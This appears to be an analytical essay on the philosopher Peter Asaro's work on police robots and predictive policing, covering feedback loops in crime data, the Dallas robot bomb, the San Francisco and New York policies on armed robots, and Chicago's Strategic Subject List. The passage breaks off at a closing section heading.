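# Peter Asaro on predictive policing and police robots

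## Early 2016: would a robot police officer be free of racial bias?

Peter Asaro is a philosopher of science, technology and media at The New School in New York. Much of his work is about weapons. He has written on drones and lethal robots from the standpoint of just war theory and human rights, and he co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, according to his staff page, The New School's *Peter Asaro*. In 2016 he turned to policing, with two papers in which he asked whether robots could lawfully and fairly use force on members of the public. In a 2019 paper, he argued that police should use artificial intelligence (AI) to care for people at risk instead of to detect threats.

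Asaro presented the earliest of these papers, "Will #BlackLivesMatter to RoboCop?", in Miami on 2 April 2016 at We Robot, an annual conference on robots and the law. The title combines the slogan Black Lives Matter with the name of the cyborg policeman in the 1987 film. In August 2014 a police officer in Ferguson, Missouri, shot dead Michael Brown, an unarmed Black eighteen-year-old. Protests followed there and, after further police killings, in cities across the United States, many of them under that slogan.

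### When police may use force

Two Supreme Court decisions set the American standard for police use of force. The first, *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), arose from a 1974 shooting in Memphis, where an officer answering a call about a prowler at night killed a fleeing teenager. The officer was "reasonably sure" that the boy was unarmed, according to FindLaw's case summary, but Tennessee law allowed him to fire anyway. The Court held that law unconstitutional for suspects like him. Police may use deadly force (force likely to cause death or serious injury) against a fleeing suspect only when nothing less would stop the escape and they have probable cause to believe the suspect poses a real danger of killing or badly injuring somebody.

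*Graham v. Connor* (1989) covers all police force, from a grip on the arm upwards. Courts ask what a reasonable officer on the scene would have done without the benefit of hindsight. They weigh how serious the suspected crime was and whether the suspect posed an immediate threat, resisted or fled. To meet this test, an officer need not have chosen the gentlest option available.

International standards are stricter. Under the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990), officers must try non-violent means first, keep any force in proportion to the offence, and get medical help to anyone they hurt. They may fire at a person only to counter a grave danger, such as an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and may shoot to kill only when this is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". According to a teaching module from UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime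 office, an officer who shoots to kill must honestly believe, for example, that the suspect is about to shoot a hostage or set off a bomb. *Garner* does not require the threat to be imminent. The Basic Principles are not a treaty, but many of their key norms are widely regarded as binding international law, according to the Geneva Academy's *Use of Force in Law Enforcement and the Right to Life*.

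All of these tests require a judgement about another person, often made within seconds. Asaro asked whether any robot in the foreseeable future could meet them, or whether lawmakers might have to revise them because of the technology, as some had argued.

### Predictive policing

His paper also draws on predictive policing, a technology that police forces already had. It applies statistical or machine-learning models to police data to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it, according to the statistician Kristian Lum's definition in *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), from the research organisation Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG). By 2016, more than 30 of the 50 largest American police forces had deployed such a system or were exploring one, according to a survey that Isaac (2018) cites in *Human in the Loop*.

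Some systems score people. PredPol, one of the largest American products, scored places. It divided a city into small cells and borrowed its mathematics from the study of earthquakes, on the theory that one burglary, like one tremor, makes another nearby more likely for a while. The predicted crime rate in cell n at time t is

$$\lambda_n(t) = \mu_n + \sum_{t_i<t} \theta\omega e^{-\omega(t-t_i)}$$

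Here μ is the cell's usual level of crime, and each past offence, at time tᵢ, adds an amount that decays at the rate ω. Police then patrol the cells with the highest values. The only inputs are the type, place and time of recorded offences, not race, and PredPol's founders described the system as race-neutral.

### Asaro's argument

Many people expect the same neutrality from a robot officer. They reason that human officers have prejudices and a computer has none, so a RoboCop would treat everybody alike. Robots may also reduce suspects' risk of injury if they help with arrests and searches, as law professor Elizabeth Joh noted in *Policing Police Robots*, written after Dallas police killed a gunman with a bomb-carrying robot in July 2016. Hamilton and Shackelford (2025) return to robots as a possible answer to police misconduct in *Robocops to the Rescue?*

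Asaro doubted that a robot police officer would be free of racial bias. In the conference's summary of the paper, *Peter Asaro on 'Will #BlackLivesMatter to RoboCop?'*, he draws on the view of many scholars that technologies embody the values of the society that produces them and often amplify its inequalities of power. If so, a RoboCop might be a more dangerous and less accountable form of racist policing than policing by humans. He is considering machines controlled by programmed computers, whether a person steers them remotely or their own software selects their actions.

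Asaro's examples come from everyday technology. Some automatic taps fail to detect dark-skinned hands, a fault that could arise without anyone intending it. Manufacturers deliberately tuned colour film to give white faces more dynamic range, at the expense of black ones. Engineers have had trouble adapting face recognition to racially diverse faces. Pacific Standard's *Are Robots Susceptible to Racial Bias?* added the example of Google's photo application, which labelled pictures of African Americans as gorillas in 2015.

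These examples are failures of sensing, and alone they don't fully support the argument. An engineer can test a sensor on a wider range of skin tones and repair it more easily than a police chief can correct an officer's prejudice. But the examples do show that a device can apply one rule to everyone and still serve some people worse.

Applying the same rule to everyone would be wrong in some encounters anyway. Asaro says officers should recognise and take special care with children, the elderly, pregnant women, people in a medical emergency, the mentally ill, the deaf and the blind, and those who use wheelchairs, canes or prosthetics. Resistance counts towards justifying force under *Graham*, and a deaf man who walks on after a shouted order can easily appear to be resisting.

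Asaro's most important claim is that systemic racism could survive even if engineers solved all of this and no robot ever treated a Black suspect worse than a white one in the same situation, because somebody would still have to decide where the robots go. He expected automated patrols to follow the data from earlier police calls and encounters. More robots would then go to poor and minority districts, where they would have more encounters and make more arrests, producing data that justify sending even more robots.

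Asaro argues that communities should help set and enforce the standards for police use of force, and help design and choose the technology. Leaving them out would make their relations with the police even more adversarial. How well this would work depends largely on whether communities could also refuse the technology. In *No Justice, No Robots*, the roboticists Williams and Haring (2023) argue that working with American police risks lending legitimacy to bad actors. A residents' panel that may only choose between models of robot could do the same.

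Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at the University of Miami, gave the formal response, which Wendy Grossman, who was there, reported in net.wars' *April 2016 Archives* (2016). Franks said that concerns like Asaro's made her sceptical of technological optimism, because people can never take themselves completely out of a system that is "humans all the way down". According to Grossman's account, deleting race from the data does not help, because other facts stand in for it, much as an employer in Glasgow can tell an applicant's religion from the name of a school. A lawyer from Jamaica asked how anyone could eliminate racism without understanding what it is. One man in the audience said that he had expected to "code blind" and defeat bias with technology until he read the paper.

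### The feedback loop in numbers

In this setting, a feedback loop is a cycle in which patrols produce crime records and police then use those records to decide where to patrol. In an invented example, two districts, A and B, have 100 offences each. For historical reasons, the police send 60 patrols to A and 40 to B, and each patrol records one offence. The records now show 60 offences in A and 40 in B, although the districts are identical.

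If the police allocate the next round of patrols in proportion to the records, they send 60 and 40 again and get the same records, so the error persists indefinitely and their data never show it. If instead they move ten more patrols each round to the district with more recorded crime, the split goes to 70–30, then 80–20, then 90–10, and after one more round B has no police and no recorded crime. Both outcomes occur even though no officer in the example, human or robot, has treated anyone unfairly during an encounter.

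So the arithmetic supports Asaro. Whether real police data behave like this is a separate matter.

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac looked for the initial error in police data. They needed a measure of crime that did not come from the police, so they chose drug use, which a national health survey measures. Combining the survey with a synthetic population of Oakland, California, they estimated that the rate of drug use varied little across the city. Yet two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods had about 200 times more drug arrests than the areas outside them. Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. Black residents would have come under targeted patrols at roughly twice the rate of white residents, though the two groups' estimated rates of drug use were about equal. They described the software as "predicting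 future policing, not future crime".

To study the loop, they added an assumption that police record 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sends them. As those extra records were fed back into the system each day, the algorithm rated the targeted cells as more and more crime-ridden relative to the rest. The simulation traces what would follow from the assumed 20% increase and does not show that Oakland's officers behaved this way. The Markup (2021) pointed out that the study also did not use any predictions PredPol had actually issued.

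PredPol gave a stronger reply in Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, saying that it did not predict drug crime because police can enforce drug laws selectively. Lum answered in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that she and Isaac chose drugs because an independent measure existed, and that any records with uneven coverage would cause the same problem, whether the unevenness came from patrols or from the public's readiness to call. Her reasoning is sound, but it leaves the size of the problem for burglary or car theft unknown.

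### What the loop does in the long run

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, used a proof instead of a simulation. Their model is an urn in which red balls stand for recorded offences in district A and black balls for those in district B. Each day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and goes to the matching district. The officer finds an offence there with a probability equal to the district's true crime rate, and if so adds another ball of the same colour to the urn.

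When the two crime rates are equal, the long-run share of red balls is random, with a beta distribution that depends only on the starting numbers of red and black balls, so it does not tend toward the true figure of 50%. If the urn starts with 60 red and 40 black balls, the long-run share averages 60% and falls within five points of that about two-thirds of the time.

Unequal crime rates make the problem worse. If the rate is 10% in A and 11% in B, and patrols are split evenly, B yields 11 of every 21 new records, or 52.4%, which is the correct share. But those records draw more patrols to B, and at every split short of 100%, B's share of new records exceeds its share of patrols, so both shares keep growing. Ensign and colleagues prove that the process ends with every patrol in B. They assume that officers find crime at exactly the true rate, so the result does not require anyone to be prejudiced.

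Calls from the public weaken the loop, because people can report a crime where no officer is on patrol. If residents of each invented district phone in 25 further offences, A has 85 records and B has 65, so A's share of patrols falls from 60% to 56.7%, then to 54.4%, and on towards 50%. Ensign and colleagues also find that reports weaken the loop. If reports and patrol discoveries carry equal weight, their formula sends 46.4% of patrols to the 10% district. The correct share is 47.6%, so the error is only about one percentage point, too small to be a runaway. In their simulations of PredPol itself on Oakland data, however, the predictions varied widely from run to run and did not settle on the true rates, even when the data included many reported incidents.

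Isaac gathers evidence that some groups report crime less readily than others, whereas the example so far assumes that people in both districts are equally ready to call. American victims reported only 40% of nonlethal violent incidents and 32% of property crimes between 1973 and 2005, and non-white victims were much less likely to report than white ones. In Milwaukee, minority neighbourhoods made about 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat Frank Jude. If residents of A report 20 offences and residents of B report 30, the patrols in the example move past an even split to 40–60, leaving A with too few police instead of too many. Uneven data can therefore do harm by sending a district either too many police or too few, a possibility that Asaro's version of the loop leaves out.

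Ensign and colleagues also propose a fix. The police discard some of the offences that patrols discover, and a larger share where they patrol more. In the example, they would keep 40% of A's 60 records and 60% of B's 40, leaving 24 each, which leads to the right answer. The filter works on the inputs, so nobody has to inspect or change the vendor's software. It depends on discoveries and reports tracking true crime, and Ensign and colleagues warn that it may fail where they do not.

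### The Los Angeles trial

Only one of these studies, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler's *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), used data on real officers. The data were arrests from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet on a side, to patrol when they had spare time on duty. Each day's boxes came from either a human analyst or PredPol's algorithm, chosen at random, and the officers did not know which. The target crimes were burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

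Over 510 test days, the racial make-up of those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days (p = 0.70). On algorithm days, total arrests were about the same in two divisions and slightly lower in the third, but arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled. Brantingham and colleagues attribute the increase to the algorithm's boxes containing more crime. Arrests per reported crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in Foothill, at 8.5% on algorithm days against 14.9% on analyst days.

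The paper discloses that Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol and were directors of it, which is a reason to read it closely. The introduction oversells the results a little. It credits the algorithm with preventing twice as much crime as the analysts, but according to a later page, the data cannot separate the algorithm's 7.4% fall in crime from the analysts' 3.5%. They are more careful about arrests. They acknowledge that they did not measure stops or searches, which matters because only 1.6% of police contacts in the city end in arrest, and that they cannot tell whether arrests were already biased.

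The trial compared the software with human analysts, so it could find only bias that the software added to theirs. It was also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop, because algorithm days and analyst days alternated within the same divisions, and whatever patrols recorded on one kind of day became part of the records used on the other. A distortion that built up over months would have affected both sides of the comparison and cancelled out.

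Brantingham and colleagues limit their conclusion to crimes that victims report, and say that pessimism may be warranted if a system uses data on arrests or on offences that police pursue at their discretion. The robot patrols Asaro imagined would mostly produce such data. A robot that roams a district and stops people generates discovered incidents, the kind that drives the feedback loop, and few people phone the police to report drug possession. The robot could also log its whole route, giving a department the patrol figures that the filter of Ensign and colleagues requires. But the filter corrects only the count of offences. Police would still decide whether to look for drug possession, and in whose streets, unless communities had the say that Asaro wanted for them.

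## Mid-2016 to 2026: should police robots be allowed to use force?

*Hands up, Don't Shoot!* (2016), Asaro's second policing paper of that year, considers what a robot may do to a person once police have deployed it. It appeared in a special issue of the *Journal of Human-Robot Interaction* on robotics law and policy. Researchers in human-robot interaction (HRI) design how robots behave around people, and Asaro asked them to stop designing one kind of robot.

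### The deadly design problem

Neither people nor robots may normally use violence on anyone. Police officers are an exception because the state authorises them to use force, sometimes lethal force, to keep the peace and protect people from an immediate threat. An engineer who builds an armed robot for the police therefore has to plan encounters that may end in violence, including what the robot must detect, what warning it gives, and what the person in front of it can do to make it stop. The engineer could also decide that nobody should build such a robot. Asaro calls this choice the "deadly design problem".

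"Hands up, don't shoot" was a chant at the Ferguson protests, and Asaro accepts that engineers might get a robot to recognise the gesture. Raised hands look much the same on everybody, so a developer can collect thousands of pictures of them and measure how often the software is wrong. The legal rules on force are harder to apply because they depend on things that no camera can see directly.

Judging whether a threat is immediate, for instance, means predicting what somebody will do in the next few seconds. A man holding a kitchen knife may be about to attack or to put it down. To judge whether force is necessary, a robot would have to compare shooting with waiting, talking or backing away, but records of past encounters show only what followed from the option the officer chose. Judging proportion means weighing the harm force would do against the harm it would prevent, and a shove that barely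 moves a young man can break an old man's hip. American courts have not reduced any of this to a formula. *Policing Police Robots* points out that the Supreme Court has avoided giving an exclusive list of factors and has called the subject a "factbound morass".

Asaro concluded that HRI researchers should adopt a moratorium on designing any robot that uses violent or lethal force against people, and should consider ethical codes and laws to prohibit such robots. The moratorium is open to revision as far as it rests on technical difficulty, because AI is improving fast and a machine does not panic. Joh suggests that robots might decide more reliably than people whether to draw a weapon. She asks whether the law should then let robots use force in fewer circumstances than officers, whose mistakes courts excuse partly because they act under stress. Asaro's later argument about self-defence does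 not depend on how good the technology is.

### Dallas, July 2016

On 7 July 2016 Micah Johnson, an army veteran, shot 12 police officers in Dallas, killing five. He then holed up in a garage and told negotiators that he would kill more. Police attached a pound of C4 explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, a Remotec F-5, drove the robot to him and detonated the explosive. According to Joh, American police had never before deliberately used a robot to deliver deadly force. The police chief, David Brown, said that any other option would have put his officers in grave danger.

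Asaro asked, "Who was controlling the bomb? Who was controlling the robot?" in a press interview that Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) excerpted under the title *When Can Police Use a 'Bomb Robot' to Kill a Suspect?* The answer is straightforward for a teleoperated robot, which a person steers at a distance. Scherer (2016) argued in *On Robot-delivered Bombs*, an essay the Future of Life Institute published four days after the shootings, that liability was the same as if the operator had placed the bomb by hand. He compared the detonation command to a sniper pulling a trigger. The ACLU, a civil-liberties group, likewise wrote that the choice of weapon generally makes no difference to the constitutional test.

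This seems right for Dallas, and for any robot whose operator makes every decision. It does not apply to an autonomous robot, whose software selects its actions. Joh doubts that human approval would help much if the person approving cannot tell how the software reached its recommendation. After a mistake, the operator, the manufacturer and the software engineer could each blame the others.

Knowing whom to sue also does not settle whether police should have the weapon, which was Asaro's main worry. He feared what would follow the killing of Johnson, though he did not call the killing itself unjustified. In Stanford CIS's *The ethics of a police robot bomb*, he said that once police departments have such weapons, they have the opportunity to use them in many kinds of situations. In Stanford CIS's *When Police Use Robots to Kill People*, he predicted that a standard practice would spread to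 cases less "cut and dry" than Dallas.

Dallas also shows a gap in the moratorium. Nobody had designed the F-5 to hurt people, and local police departments already owned hundreds of robots, most of them for bomb disposal. Even if every HRI researcher had kept to the moratorium for a decade, the police could still have done what they did, and only a rule on how police use robots would have stopped them.

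### New York and the argument from self-defence

New York considered such a rule in 2021. After videos of a police robot dog in the Bronx went viral, council members Ben Kallos and Vanessa Gibson introduced a fifteen-line bill on 18 March. According to Wood's *A New York City Councilmember has proposed the first bill*, it would have stopped the New York Police Department (NYPD) from using, or threatening to use, a robot armed with any weapon. A second clause covered any robot, armed or not, that police used in a way likely to cause serious harm. In *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* (2021), Human Rights Watch urged other cities and countries to copy the bill. The NYPD gave up its lease on the dog that year.

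In Stanford CIS's *A New York Lawmaker Wants to Ban Police Use of Armed Robots*, Asaro comments on the bill, saying that police officers who kill somebody almost always claim self-defence. He says a robot has no right to self-defence, and asks what could then justify it in killing anyone.

The premise about robots is hard to dispute while the law treats them as property. Joh accepts that a robot that is merely property should not defend itself against a human attacker, even on police duty. She is less sure that courts will keep treating robots as mere property, since they may come to compare them with animals. She considers letting a robot use proportionate, non-lethal force to avoid being destroyed, if a person authorises it. Even under that rule, police could not kill someone for destroying a robot.

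The argument also works for teleoperated robots. An operator in a van two streets away is in no danger either, and cannot claim to have feared for their life. If Asaro is right about how often officers rely on self-defence, the usual justification for police shootings disappears when a robot takes the officer's place.

The argument rules out killing to protect the robot or its distant operator, but not killing to protect a hostage or officers nearby. Under *Garner*, the Supreme Court's 1985 decision on deadly force, the threat that justifies such force may be to the officer "or to others". If a robot shot a man who was about to kill a hostage, it would be protecting the hostage, and whether the robot had any rights of its own would not matter.

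Dallas is an imperfect example of this gap. Brown's reason was the danger to his officers, but much of that danger would have come from going in to get Johnson. Sending a robot spares officers that danger, which can weaken the police's claim that they had to kill. Whether the Dallas police could safely have waited is a question of fact. Scherer thought the legal standard was met, while Welinder, in *Police Robots Could Reduce the Use of Deadly Force*, wrote that too little was known to say.

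### San Francisco changes its mind

On 29 November 2022 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let police use robots for lethal force. According to CNAS's *How 'Killer Robots' Can Help Us Learn from Mistakes* (2023), the policy required an imminent risk of death to "members of the public or officers" and a threat that officers could not subdue after trying other kinds of force or de-escalation. In the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022), the police chief, William Scott, called such use "a last resort option". The supervisors based their policy on protecting people, so Asaro's point about self-defence could not have ruled it out.

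After protests, the board voted unanimously a week later, on 6 December, to ban lethal use for the time being and sent the issue back to a committee, according to the Associated Press' *San Francisco supervisors bar police robots from using deadly force for now* (2022). *Wired* quoted Asaro after each vote, and he discussed the policy on the radio with one of the supervisors. The New School's *Professor Peter Asaro Speaks with San Francisco Board of Supervisors*, which announced the broadcast, wrongly described the robots as killing "without human intervention". The law professor Ashley Deeks explained in the University of Virginia's *Killer Robots Have Been Approved to Fight Crime* that officers would operate the robots remotely and that none could choose a target by itself.

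In 2016 the ACLU accepted that killing by remote-controlled robot might be appropriate in extraordinary situations, but after the San Francisco votes it wanted to prohibit police from using robots to "kill, subdue, push, constrain, or otherwise control or harm people". It argued that scenarios in which a killer robot sounds reasonable are a tiny fraction of those in which police use force, and that much of that force is unjustified.

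### Do rare uses become routine?

Asaro bases his prediction on the history of SWAT teams, the heavily armed units of American police forces. He says police created them for bank robberies and armed riots but now use them overwhelmingly to serve drug warrants, as many as 60,000 times a year. He worries that one hostage rescue by a robot could justify a similar expansion. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, made the same argument against San Francisco's policy under the name "mission creep", and gave the example of military-grade Predator drones flying over protests.

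The prediction has not come true for killing. According to the ACLU, Dallas was still the only time American police had used a robot to kill when the San Francisco dispute took place. EFF mentioned no second case in its long call for a ban in June 2026, though it had every reason to. Har and Lauer (2022), in *Police can now legally use killer robots and they've already deployed them*, counted only a few uses of weaponised robots of any kind.

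Unarmed police machines have spread rapidly. More than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams in the United States and Canada now use Spot, the robot dog made by Boston Dynamics, according to Bloomberg's *Boston Dynamic Robot Dogs Increasingly Used By Police Departments* (2025). TechSpot reports that by February 2026 over 1,000 American public safety agencies had the federal waivers they need to send out drones as first responders. The Federal Aviation Administration had sped up the waiver process in April 2025.

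Asaro's prediction was conditional. He said the use of armed robots would widen once it became standard practice, which never happened, partly because people who shared his worry stopped it in San Francisco. His comparison with SWAT teams also fits some machines better than others. A department pays for a standing SWAT team every day, so it has a reason to keep the team busy. It would have the same reason to use a fleet of armed drones, but not a bomb taped to a borrowed robot.

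### What distance does to an officer

The best case for police robots starts from the same fact as Asaro's argument, that when police use a robot, no officer is in danger. Scherer observes that officers who are afraid or believe they are in danger can panic and shoot when they should not. He suggests that this may have happened when police killed Philando Castile, shortly before the Dallas attack. An officer in a control room has no need to shoot first. Hamilton and Shackelford add that robots could reduce misconduct because police and citizens would meet face to face less often.

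Welinder cites a 2014 case in which police in Albuquerque sent a robot to release chemical munitions into a motel room where a man had barricaded himself with a gun. He surrendered. She argues that a robot can make a threat less immediate and so remove the need for deadly force, which leaves the suspect alive to stand trial.

Operating robots from a distance also has drawbacks. Scherer himself expects commanders to order force more readily when none of their own people are at risk, as critics of military drones have argued. EFF warns that armed robots would probably increase excessive force, because an officer on the scene generally has better information than one watching a screen. Nobody in this debate offers a measurement of whether the benefit of calmer operators would outweigh the harm from poorer information.

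A contributor to the political science blog Duck of Minerva argues that a robot that can deliver a lethal attack can, in most normal situations, deliver tear gas or a stun grenade instead. I think this point is more decisive than either of the previous two. If so, the benefits Welinder describes require a robot, perhaps one with gas, but seldom one that kills. However, weapons labelled non-lethal are not reliably so. Joh cites at least 48 deaths in 2015 in incidents where police used Tasers. Asaro's moratorium covers violent force as well as lethal force, so it would rule out the Albuquerque robot if its makers had designed it to release gas. That is a real drawback, and his case would be stronger if it distinguished between using gas to end a siege and using a bomb to kill someone.

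### Regulate, prohibit or refuse

Joh would prohibit less than Asaro, and for less time. She supports a ban on robots that decide for themselves to use a weapon, but only until policies exist on control, security and accountability. After that she wants uniform national rules. The federal government cannot dictate policy to local police, so she proposes giving a department federal grants for robots only if it does not enable them to use deadly force without specific guidelines in place. She also doubts that American police would accept a lasting ban once criminals had armed robots of their own.

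*Regulating Police Robots* (2023) likewise weighs benefits, such as search and rescue by swarms of small robots, against risks, and treats robots that can use force as a reason to rethink the rules on force. The Policing Project's *Police Robots* offers a framework for "balanced regulation" that covers both drones and ground robots. The weakness of this approach is that a city that plans to regulate armed robots later may already own some by then. Joh's own example is body cameras, which many departments bought before they had detailed policies on using them. A temporary ban, lifted when the rules are ready, would avoid this problem, and Joh and Asaro could both agree to it.

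Williams and Haring reject both approaches. They argue that collaboration requires trust and that roboticists have no good grounds for trusting the police, so no work with them is justifiable, whether or not the robots are armed. Their position grew out of a 2020 open letter, #NoJusticeNoRobots. The Dallas case gives them some support, since it shows that a designer who builds a robot for a harmless purpose cannot control what police do with it. But the F-5 is ordinarily used to keep people away from bombs, and a roboticist who refuses to build it gives up that protection too. Refusal by academics would also do little to stop police departments from buying robots from companies.

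Some researchers have studied such encounters. In *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025), a robot opposes a human shooter. Asaro's moratorium would allow a robot to distract a gunman but not to injure him.

### Robots and rules in late 2026

Robots that patrol have done worse than robots that police send into sieges. 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting* reports that in August 2026 the non-profit outlet Proof News counted at least 21 deployments of security robots since 2015, at least 13 of which had ended. New York dropped its subway robot when the pilot expired in 2024. Dublin, Ohio, ended a two-year pilot after less than ten months, during which its park robot identified no crimes and led to no tickets or arrests. At San Antonio's airport, a robot on a one-month test had trouble scanning badges and finding its way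 around. These jobs are far simpler than judging whether a man with a knife is about to attack. Still, the count covers particular products, some of them years old, so it is weak evidence about what newer AI could do.

Whether police robots carry weapons depends largely on their makers. In 2022 Boston Dynamics and five other leading companies spoke out against weaponising their products, according to Fortune (2023). Axon, a large police supplier, paused work on Taser drones for school shootings after a national backlash. EFF sees this restraint weakening. In June 2026 it quoted Adam Bry, chief executive of the drone maker Skydio, as saying it was "misguided" for a company to ban customers from arming its drones. Bry was talking about the military, but Skydio also supplies fleets of drones to police. Another company, Campus Guardian Angel, planned trials in Georgia and Florida schools for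 autumn 2026, using drones designed to crash into a gunman or shoot irritants at him. EFF objects that demonstrations have used stationary mannequins, and that a gunman who fires at a small drone may hit people fleeing behind it.

Asaro has continued to argue for limits on autonomous weapons, most recently in a statement on ethics at United Nations talks in May 2025, published by ICRAC (2025), the robot arms control committee he co-founded. Guariglia (2026), in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, written for EFF, applies the concern to American cities, where he says no laws protect residents from armed police drones and robots. His claim is a campaigner's summary, not a survey of state law, but bills have made slow progress. In March 2025, Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* described proposals in several states,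 none of which had passed. The Massachusetts bill exempted police bomb squads, while Montana's would have applied to local police.

New York City's police wrote their own strict policy and can change it. The NYPD's *Remote Controlled Robots* (2026), dated 4 February, covers two tracked models and the robot dog that the department brought back in 2023. A trained operator must stay at the scene and keep continuous control. The robots carry no weapons, and officers may not use them for routine patrol, crowd control or immobilising a suspect, which seems to exclude even a gas robot like Albuquerque's.

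Council member Jennifer Gutiérrez wants to put the restriction into law. Her bill, *NYC Council Introduction 871* (2026), would ban armed police robots and any use of a robot that is substantially likely to cause physical injury. It was introduced on 30 April and went to the council's public safety committee. San Francisco's ban covers only deadly force. EFF says a good law must also cover pepper spray, rubber bullets and Tasers, and must apply to drones as well as robots.

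## 2019: from detecting threats to caring for people at risk

Asaro's third policing paper, *AI Ethics in Predictive Policing*, appeared in the June 2019 issue of IEEE Technology and Society Magazine. In it he returns from robots to software that forecasts crime. In 2016 he had worried that robot patrols would follow biased data. Now he argues that correcting the data would not be enough, because much depends on what police do with a prediction.

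### Models of Threat and Ethics of Care

Asaro compares two approaches to design. Designers who follow what he calls Models of Threat assume that the world divides into threats and non-threats, and that sorting it correctly is the first step in deciding how to act. The sorting may be a sliding score, as long as the designers expect police to act on it. These designers measure success mainly by accuracy, and they collect more and more data to improve it. They largely assume they can do this without considering what the police will do afterwards.

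Under an Ethics of Care, designers consider the prediction and the response together. They aim to benefit everyone the system holds data on, as well as its users and society. They treat the relationship between police and community as primary and ask how a new tool would affect it. They look for what leads people to offend and for ways to make offending less likely, whereas designers using Models of Threat try to predict the next offence so that an officer can be there.

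Asaro says that neither term is original. Security engineers have used "threat modelling" since at least the early 2000s to find and rank weaknesses in computer systems, and scholars of international relations study "threat perception" between states. Carol Gilligan introduced the ethics of care in the late 1970s to explain how children develop morally. In the early 1980s Nel Noddings extended it into a moral theory based on relationships between caregivers and the people they care for. Asaro uses the names to evoke these traditions but does not claim that the designers of his examples had them in mind.

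Asaro complains that most work on AI ethics stops at making systems accurate, fair and transparent. He cites COMPAS, software that predicts whether convicted people in Florida will reoffend. Its error rates were similar for Black and white people, but it was more likely to predict wrongly that Black people would reoffend and that white people would not. Even if engineers evened out those errors, judges would still be lengthening sentences because of crimes people had not committed. Asaro thinks questions like whether they should do so get too little attention.

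### Precrime

Asaro regards Models of Threat as the default in predictive policing and connects them with "precrime", an idea from science fiction. In Philip K. Dick's *The Minority Report* (1956), which Steven Spielberg filmed in 2002, police arrest people for murders they have not yet committed. The comparison is so common that PredPol's website assured visitors the company was not selling "Minority Report" technology.

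The reasoning behind precrime is that if the purpose of policing is to reduce crime, preventing an offence is better than investigating it later. Asaro grants that the intuition is strong, and thinks this makes it an easy argument to win inside a bureaucracy. But this reasoning favours deterrence over the other aims of criminal justice, retribution and reform, and encourages police to treat people as guilty of acts they may never commit.

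Asaro's objection must be to preventing crime by treating particular people as offenders in advance. He can't object to prevention itself, since the programme he most admires was also meant to prevent violence. Two projects in Chicago show the difference.

### The heat list

Chicago had 758 homicides and more than 4,300 shootings in 2016. Its police had been using the Strategic Subject List (SSL), which officers called the "heat list", since 2012. A researcher at the Illinois Institute of Technology developed it as an experiment. According to Asaro, early versions took about 48 factors from police records, including a person's arrests, convictions and gang affiliations, and whether they had been a victim of crime. The software also considered the same factors for people arrested with that person, and combined everything into a score from 1 to 500.

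The list included more than 398,000 people, 1,400 of whom were rated high-risk. Of the 258 with the top score, only 48% had a previous arrest for a gun crime. Asaro adds that many people on the list had no arrests at all, which seems to conflict with his statement that the names came from arrest records. Susser (2021), in *Predictive Policing and the Ethics of Preemption*, writes more cautiously that the vast majority, though not all, had some kind of criminal record, and that 13% had never been charged with a violent crime.

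The score estimated a person's risk of being involved in violence, as shooter or victim. One reason to combine the two was that many shootings in Chicago avenge earlier ones, so the same people are often both shooters and victims. Another was that a police department's results depend on the number of violent crimes, and a likely victim adds to that number as much as a likely shooter does. Asaro objects that people with violent acquaintances may be more likely to get shot without being any more likely to shoot someone.

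The single score combines the risk of being shot with the risk of shooting somebody. For example, two hypothetical men might each have a 10% chance of being involved in a shooting. One has a 9% chance of being shot and a 1% chance of shooting somebody, and for the other the figures are reversed. They get the same score, although the first mainly needs protection and the second mainly needs a reason not to pick up a gun.

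Many officers did not know that the list mixed the two groups and assumed that everyone on it was a violent offender. They used it to decide whom to watch and whom to round up for questioning after a violent crime. They also made "custom notification" visits, in which, according to Susser, teams of officers warned people that they were under extra scrutiny. A student essay published by Harvard says that social workers also took part, so the programme was not purely enforcement. Still, Asaro concludes that the police treated even likely victims as threats.

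### Summer jobs

The City of Chicago began One Summer as a pilot in 2011, under the slogan "Nothing Stops a Bullet Like a Job". The following year, the University of Chicago Crime Lab studied a version called One Summer Plus in a controlled trial. The programme offered young people training sessions and eight weeks of minimum-wage work for 25 hours a week, mostly with local community organisations.

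The organisers mostly used the data to choose schools. They took applications at 13 public schools in violent, low-income neighbourhoods and selected more than 700 people aged 14 to 21. The applicants had missed an average of six weeks of school in the previous year, and about 20% had been arrested at some point. The organisers may have screened individual applicants further, but Asaro stresses that the programme did not need a detailed ranking, because anybody who lived in such an area counted as at risk.

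The contrast between the two projects is less clear-cut than Asaro makes it. They differed in whether they picked out individuals or schools, whether police or employers responded, and whether people had asked to take part. If one worked better than the other, any of these differences could be the reason. One Summer Plus also used hardly any AI, so it is an odd model for designing AI with care.

Asaro himself connects the two projects when he remarks that the police could have used the SSL to recruit young people for One Summer, so that the same scores led to job offers. He quotes John Hollywood, a RAND researcher who studied the SSL, as saying that making reasonable predictions is fairly easy and that agencies should worry most about "what they plan to do as a result". This version of the argument is more convincing than the contrast between the two projects. It also leaves open that a ranking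 might sometimes help, because a programme that waits for applications will miss people who never apply, some of whom may be at the greatest risk.

### What gets into the data

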